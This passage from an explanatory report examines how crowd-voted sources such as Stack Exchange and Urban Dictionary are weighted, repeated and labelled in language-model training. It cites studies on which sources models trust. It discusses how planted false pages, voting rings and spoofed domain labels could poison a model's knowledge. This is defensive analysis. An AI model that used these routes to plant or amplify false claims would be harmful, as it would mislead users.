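Votes can train a model only on the kinds of answers voters had a chance to judge, no matter how a builder weights the votes. Voters rarely see answers to a different question, for example, so their votes give a model little practice at rejecting them. Rosset and colleagues found that a small model trained on upvotes alone agreed with human judges in 51.1% of comparisons between answers, barely better than guessing.

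The researchers added pairs designed to teach relevance, use of evidence, truthfulness and thoroughness. Agreement with the judges rose to 58.1%. On a separate test of ranking Stack Exchange answers above answers to related questions, the relevance pairs alone raised the score from 31 to 64 out of 100. Giving votes a smaller share of the training signal can therefore improve a model even if every vote is honest, and it reduces how much a voting ring can influence the model.

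### Weighting whole sources

For pretraining, builders have to choose how much text to take from each source or subject. They used to set these shares largely by hand, but they can now estimate them by experiment. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that the Allen Institute for AI developed for Olmo 3:

1. Divide the data into groups, such as 24 subjects.
2. Train many small models, each on a different mixture of the groups.
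3. Fit a formula that predicts test results from the mixture.
4. Choose the mixture with the best predicted results, within a limit on how often training may repeat any group's text.

With 24 groups, the standard recipe needs 75 small models of about 30 million parameters each. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models and data that grew to 64 groups, the learned mixture improved results by 11.6% over using each group in proportion to its size.

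The results come from 52 tests of mathematics, programming and question answering. A mixture learned this way weights each source by how much it improves those scores, regardless of how easily strangers can alter its pages. If none of the tests covers slang, they give no reason to include it. Adding a test of rare words, or of resistance to planted claims, would change which mixture counts as best.

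The groups being weighted may also be too broad to separate one site from another. Olmo 3's builders weighted web pages by subject, and the learned mixture greatly increased the share of science and software. This would have given more weight to both a forum answer about a software error and the manufacturer's own manual.

#### Repeating the best-rated pages

Within each subject, Olmo 3's builders sorted pages into 20 tiers by their quality classifier's score and repeated the highest-rated pages in training. In an example they published, they leave out the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times, the most they allowed for any page.

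Deduplication had already cut the web collection from 38.7 billion pages to 9.7 billion, and would have removed most word-for-word copies of a false claim. But if the remaining page reached the top tier, the builders' procedure could train the model on it seven times. Because the classifier scores wording and not truth, a planted page would be more likely to reach that tier if it clearly answered a common question.

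Repetition matters most for subjects that few other pages cover. If all of the roughly 15 false texts in the earlier estimate for an obscure term reached the top tier, where the model trains on each text seven times, it would process false text on the term about 105 times, even if nobody planted another page. But training on one text seven times may have less effect than training on seven different texts.

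A model builder could keep most of the benefit of giving pages extra weight by repeating a page in the training data only if its main claims also appear in sources that do not copy from it. This would protect against a single planted page, but accurate pages on subjects that nobody else has written about would also get no extra weight.

### Telling the model where text came from

A developer can label the text and let the model learn what the label means, instead of changing how much of a source the model trains on. In the simplest version, each document starts with the name of its website.

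Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to test how junk text affects what a model learns. One eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, with each person appearing 100 times. The rest was junk, which covered so many people that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored, relative to its size, by as much as a factor of 20. Putting the same special marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. With the marker and 300 appearances per person, there was no loss.

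The model learned that the marker meant "useful" from the text that followed it, without explicit instruction. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could work the same way. But their junk text was only hard to remember and did not contradict the useful biographies, so the experiment does not show that a label helps a model reject false statements.

#### Real web addresses

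Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's domain name above its text as a label for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of one trained on 240 billion tokens without the names.

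Users could also steer the model with the labels. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the researchers put the name of a trivia site above them, and 53.6% when they used the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results, so the model had learned to respond to what an address looks like as well as to particular sites. Anyone who can choose the label may be able to benefit from a good site's reputation.

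Results from later experiments differ on which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and subject labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finely graded labels also helped, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference when placed before the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that labels can make a model worse at inferring the type of text from a short passage. None of these experiments used vote counts as labels, so it is unclear whether a model would learn to discount an answer marked as disputed.

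#### Learning whom to believe

A label could also affect how readily a model accepts new claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people meaningless aliases. One tag, a random string of letters, always introduced correct statements of who an alias stood for, while another tag always introduced wrong ones. The model also trained on questions and answers that showed which statements were right.

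The researchers then trained the model on new aliases with the same two tags but without any questions. The model absorbed more of the statements that carried the reliable tag, even though nothing in the new text confirmed them. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. In one test, the model absorbed more of the statements with a new tag than of those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

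If large models do the same with real websites, a site with a good record would need less outside filtering. But that record would also make a rare false entry more persuasive. Zhemao's fictional silver mine, for example, would have been more believable because of Wikipedia's accurate articles. "Reliable" here also means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. If most of the text in a small language comes from a captured wiki, a model could learn to trust that wiki because its articles agree with each other.

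### Which sources models already prefer

Even without deliberate labels, language models favour some sources over others when claims conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory statements about fictional people, places and products, and attributed the statements to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. The models could not have learned the answers in training, so any consistent change in their choices came from the source.

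Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured social media accounts with more followers, and people can buy followers.

Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers set one government statement against a contradictory statement from social media and varied how they presented the social media side:

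| Social media side | Average shift towards it, in percentage points | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the statement | 34 | Social media |
| One user, with the statement shown twice | 30 | Social media |
| Two users named above a single copy | 6 | Government |

A second copy of the text from the same person influenced the models almost as much as a copy from a second person. Naming two supporters above a single copy had little effect. The models responded mainly to repeated text, much as a net score responds to repeated votes.

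Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answer with and without the extra copy, and also told it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition then fell by 78% when government and social media sources conflicted. All of these tests made the models choose immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. A retrieval system could also remove exact copies before the model reads them, though paraphrases would be harder to remove.

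#### Preference without good judgement

Other tests suggest that models respond to a source's name more consistently than to its reliability. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories that said the same thing but carried different outlets' names. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets, and instructions to ignore the source had little effect. One small OpenAI model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its account name on X.

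A model's preference for certain websites can be strong enough to give users a worse result. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. It looked at cases where one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than another, and the model picked only one of the two. If the worse item came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the model typically picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the websites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

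These were mostly shops, booking sites and publishers, not forums. But Song and colleagues found a cause of source preference that applies to forums too. Models learned to prefer a source when it supplied the better item more often in preference training, and balancing the examples reduced an existing preference. A builder who always pairs a good Stack Exchange answer with a poor Reddit one could therefore train a model to judge answers by their site instead of their content.

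Three other tests found that models make poor use of information about reliability:

- *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model consistently put reliable sources above unreliable ones when the two conflicted, although models that reason before answering did better.
- *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found no significant link, in a check of two models, between a source's reliability and how far its claim changed their answers.
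- *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) labelled corrupted search results with a source. One model adopted 82.6% of them under the name of Wikipedia and 81.5% under the name of Reddit. An explicit "low reliability" label reduced this only to 78.0%.

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. Schuster's models had only the source to go on, while models in the other tests could also rely on how plausible a claim sounded or how well it fitted what they had learned in training. A builder therefore cannot assume that a model will give a forum post less weight just because its source is visible. Removing a doubtful page before it reaches the model is more reliable than labelling it.

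### What it costs to count these sites less

Excluding crowd-voted sites would keep out their planted entries, but it would also remove knowledge that institutions rarely publish. A software company may not document an error that appears when its program runs alongside a competitor's. Many slang words appear in Urban Dictionary years before a professional dictionary records them, if one ever does. The votes are also useful, since votes from Stack Exchange improved Alibaba's chatbot at creative writing as well as coding.

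General benchmarks measure these losses poorly. Neither Li's tests of added reference sites nor the trial of blocking user-generated pages was designed to measure knowledge of slang, so a builder who relied on them could remove a community's words from the training data without seeing scores drop.

Institutional sources also have biases. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that interest groups can capture or lobby them. They add that institutions tend to reproduce society's inequalities, so members of a marginalised group may be more credible about their own treatment than an official account. The Oxford dictionary's "rabid feminist" example passed through professional editors. Giving official sources more weight would make it harder for other texts to outweigh such judgements.

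Reliability ratings face the same objection, because somebody has to decide them. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) notes that people can contest such ratings and argues that the ratings should not decide whether a fact-checking system calls a claim true. A single rating for a whole site is also too broad. Stack Overflow may deserve a high weight on why a program crashes but a lower one on whether the fix is secure. Khan's models made similar distinctions between academic publications, choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

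Builders can also treat a site's text and its votes separately. For example, they could train on Urban Dictionary's definitions and ignore its votes. With Stack Exchange, they could use votes to form preference pairs but run the code where possible and let the test results override the votes. No such test exists for disputed definitions or matters of taste, and a builder who gives one group's votes less weight is choosing to give another group's more influence.
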